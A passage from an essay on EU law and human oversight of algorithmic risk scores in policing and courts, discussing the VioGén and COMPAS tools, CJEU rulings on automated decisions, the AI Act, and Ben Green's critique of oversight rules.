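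The better evidence that Ana decided on the score alone is that she never opened a file. An inspector would need the computer's access log to find this out. Her perfect agreement rate is not proof, since a careful officer might also agree with every score.

Berta reads each file and writes down a risk level before she looks at the score. Her level differs from the score in 20 of 100 cases. If she changes her level to match the score in 5 of those 20, she has plainly made the decisions herself, although the score has altered 5 outcomes. If she changes it in all 20, her final levels match the score in every case. A court that looked only for human involvement would still find plenty, because she read every file.

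Clara also reads the files, but like officers using VioGén she may only raise the level. Whether her decisions are solely automated may depend on who complains. If the score is low, Clara can raise the level, so a woman who gets too little protection can blame a human decision. If Clara thinks a high score exaggerates the risk, she cannot lower the level. The man then faces close surveillance that no one had the power to refuse in his case, and he could argue that this decision rests solely on automated processing. The police could reply that Clara used her judgment when she filled in the form, but that is a weak answer because people enter the facts behind nearly every score.

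The AI Act's exception also depends on the order of work, because the human assessment must already rest on objective facts when the tool supports it. Berta's method fits that description if her files contain such facts, but Ana's does not.

The closest ruling from criminal law is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which the European Commission uses as a guide to what human assessment means. It concerned software that checks airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) required a person to review every match individually, using objective criteria to decide whether the passenger might really be involved. A signature like Ana's would not meet that requirement.

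### When a score counts as the decision

A credit case extended the definition of an automated decision to those who only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. After a bank turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

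In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as saying that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The law firm Bristows' note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the judges read the GDPR rule on automated decisions as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

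The ruling does not bind police directly, because the GDPR does not govern their work on crime. But Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses nearly the same words as the GDPR, and the two laws define profiling identically, so the court would probably start from the same reasoning. In criminal justice, too, one body can calculate a score and another make the decision. Spanish police calculate a VioGén level and send it to a judge, who may refuse a restraining order partly because the level is low. If judges relied on the level heavily enough, it could itself count as the decision.

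Proving strong reliance would be difficult. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". That finding describes how often decisions matched low scores, but it does not by itself show how much the score influenced the bank. Agreement is better evidence of reliance for loans, because a bank often knows little about a new customer beyond what the agency tells it. A Spanish police officer has interviewed the woman, so even if officers keep the automatic level 95% of the time, as is often claimed, that would not show that they draw strongly on it.

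For most of the American tools, the argument would fail on the facts. Dane County's commissioner departed from about a quarter of the recommendations he saw, and Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommended diversions. An advocate could still try to show that decision-makers relied strongly on the scores for a particular group of defendants, such as those with the highest scores. A country that lost such a case could pass a law authorising the automated decision, with a right to human intervention.

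### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

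Such a right could have helped Loomis in Wisconsin, where he could correct the facts behind his COMPAS score but could not learn how much each one mattered. Peter would learn from his explanation that, under the invented points table, he would have had 5 points and a "moderate" label without the old conviction. He could then see that the conviction was worth disputing.

This ruling applies less readily to criminal justice than the SCHUFA ruling does. Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive gives people access to their data, the purposes of its use and, where known, its origin, but does not mention the logic of a decision. The directive's preamble does refer to an explanation of the decision, but a preamble helps courts interpret a law and does not normally create a right by itself. Countries may also restrict access to protect an investigation or other people's rights.

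The AI Act fills part of this gap. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask whoever used a listed high-risk system in making it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so a suspect would not have to prove that the officer behaved like Ana. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. The right is therefore probably of little use against police tools until then, and perhaps until 2030 against existing ones.

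### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the laboratory experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, thinks that laws like these rest on a mistake. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policy texts from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against them has five steps:

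1. Governments accept an algorithm's risks on the condition that a person can catch its mistakes and take individual circumstances into account.
2. People cannot do this reliably.
3. Human oversight therefore leaves most of the original dangers in place.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes flawed tools look acceptable, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it.
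5. Governments should therefore stop treating oversight as a sufficient safeguard.

The first step fairly describes many policies. Developers of American risk tools, for example, answer complaints about errors by pointing out that judges may override the score.

For the second step, Green cites research on both automation bias and bad overrides. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system accepted about three times as many as were correct. American judges often rejected recommendations to release people. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Green sees a deeper problem in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to judge when it is wrong. That may be harder than making a prediction themselves.

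These findings support the second step, but the London officers followed the machine too readily, while the judges departed from it too often. A rule that encourages overrides might have helped in London and done harm in an American bail court. The findings are therefore strong evidence against using one oversight rule in every setting, but weaker evidence that good oversight is impossible in any particular setting.

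Green's best example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers made mistakes, but they had not chosen the system.

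The fourth step also includes a claim about what governments would otherwise do, which is harder to prove. Green shows that officials and judges defended tools by pointing to human discretion. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that discretion to allow COMPAS at sentencing. This does not show that officials and judges would have rejected the tools if they had doubted human oversight, because they might have adopted them with no safeguard.

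He finds a contradiction in *Loomis* as well. The score was supposed to improve sentencing, but the court upheld the sentence because the score had made no difference. If a score may never change a decision, there is no point in showing it to a judge. This is a good criticism of the court's defense of that sentence, but it does not apply to every rule against sole reliance, because a score can change some decisions without being the only reason for any of them.

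### What defenders of oversight can answer

One answer is that agencies can design oversight better, by making staff record their own view first, as Berta does, or by requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green accepts that such measures might help and calls the question open. His experiment with Chen gives modest support, since deciding first made people slightly more accurate but no better at telling good advice from bad.

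His point about skill is also weaker when the overseer has information that the tool lacks. A judge with a hospital letter explaining Peter's missed court date does not need to be better than the software at statistical prediction. Green's evidence comes largely from experiments in which people had little or no such information.

Green acknowledges that some real-world overrides help, such as those by Allegheny County's child welfare staff. But the later finding that most of the 62 American bail judges did worse than their tool largely supports him. A legislator writing a rule for all judges has to plan for the majority.

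There are also reasons besides accuracy to want a human decision. A person can hear an objection, show mercy to a 19-year-old and be held accountable for the result. Green agrees that some decisions need individual judgment, so he would keep algorithms out of many of them. Someone who values being heard for its own sake could accept his evidence about accuracy and still want Article 11.

Green rejects fully automatic decisions in these settings, so the most common reply to him, that removing the human would be worse, does not answer his argument. A better reply is that his fallback, often a human deciding without an algorithm, can also be untested. Before VioGén, a Spanish woman's protection depended on the experience of whichever officer was on duty, and nobody had tested that arrangement.

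### Proof before use

Green would instead require an agency to justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that the use crosses no "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. It would then have to consider together how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far independent checks and open access to the code and data justify trust in the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little individual judgment | Decision needs much individual judgment |
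|---|---|---|
| Algorithm has not earned trust | Mainly or only humans, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only humans |
| Algorithm has earned trust | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

Sentencing belongs in the right-hand column. A tool with a secret formula, such as COMPAS, would fail the openness test, so judges would decide without it. Judges could keep using an open, well-tested tool only if research showed that they made better decisions with it.

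That research would begin with laboratory experiments on members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and continue with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish its evidence and a plan for monitoring the tool in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

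The AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe the human oversight in that assessment. Unlike Green's rule, it does not require them to test whether the oversight works. To run such a test, a police force might give officers 200 practice files, 180 with correct scores and 20 with planted errors, and count how many errors they caught and how many correct scores they wrongly changed. Comparing them with a randomly chosen group of officers who worked without scores would show whether the tool helped at all.

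Such a test would have exposed Ana at once. It would be worse at predicting what officers do after several years, since the influence of Virginia's scores faded within three. Officers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they do on a night shift. Cost is another obstacle. Durham gave up HART partly because it could not spare the resources to keep improving it, and a small force might drop a useful tool rather than pay for a test.

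The result might also be inconclusive, as it was in Dane County, where the trial could not detect a small improvement. Green would then reject the tool, because the agency has the burden of proof. Rejecting a bail score that changes few decisions would make little difference. The choice is harder for a system like VioGén, which also prompts officers to ask about strangulation and reminds them to call the woman again. A police force could keep the questions and reminders and test only the score.
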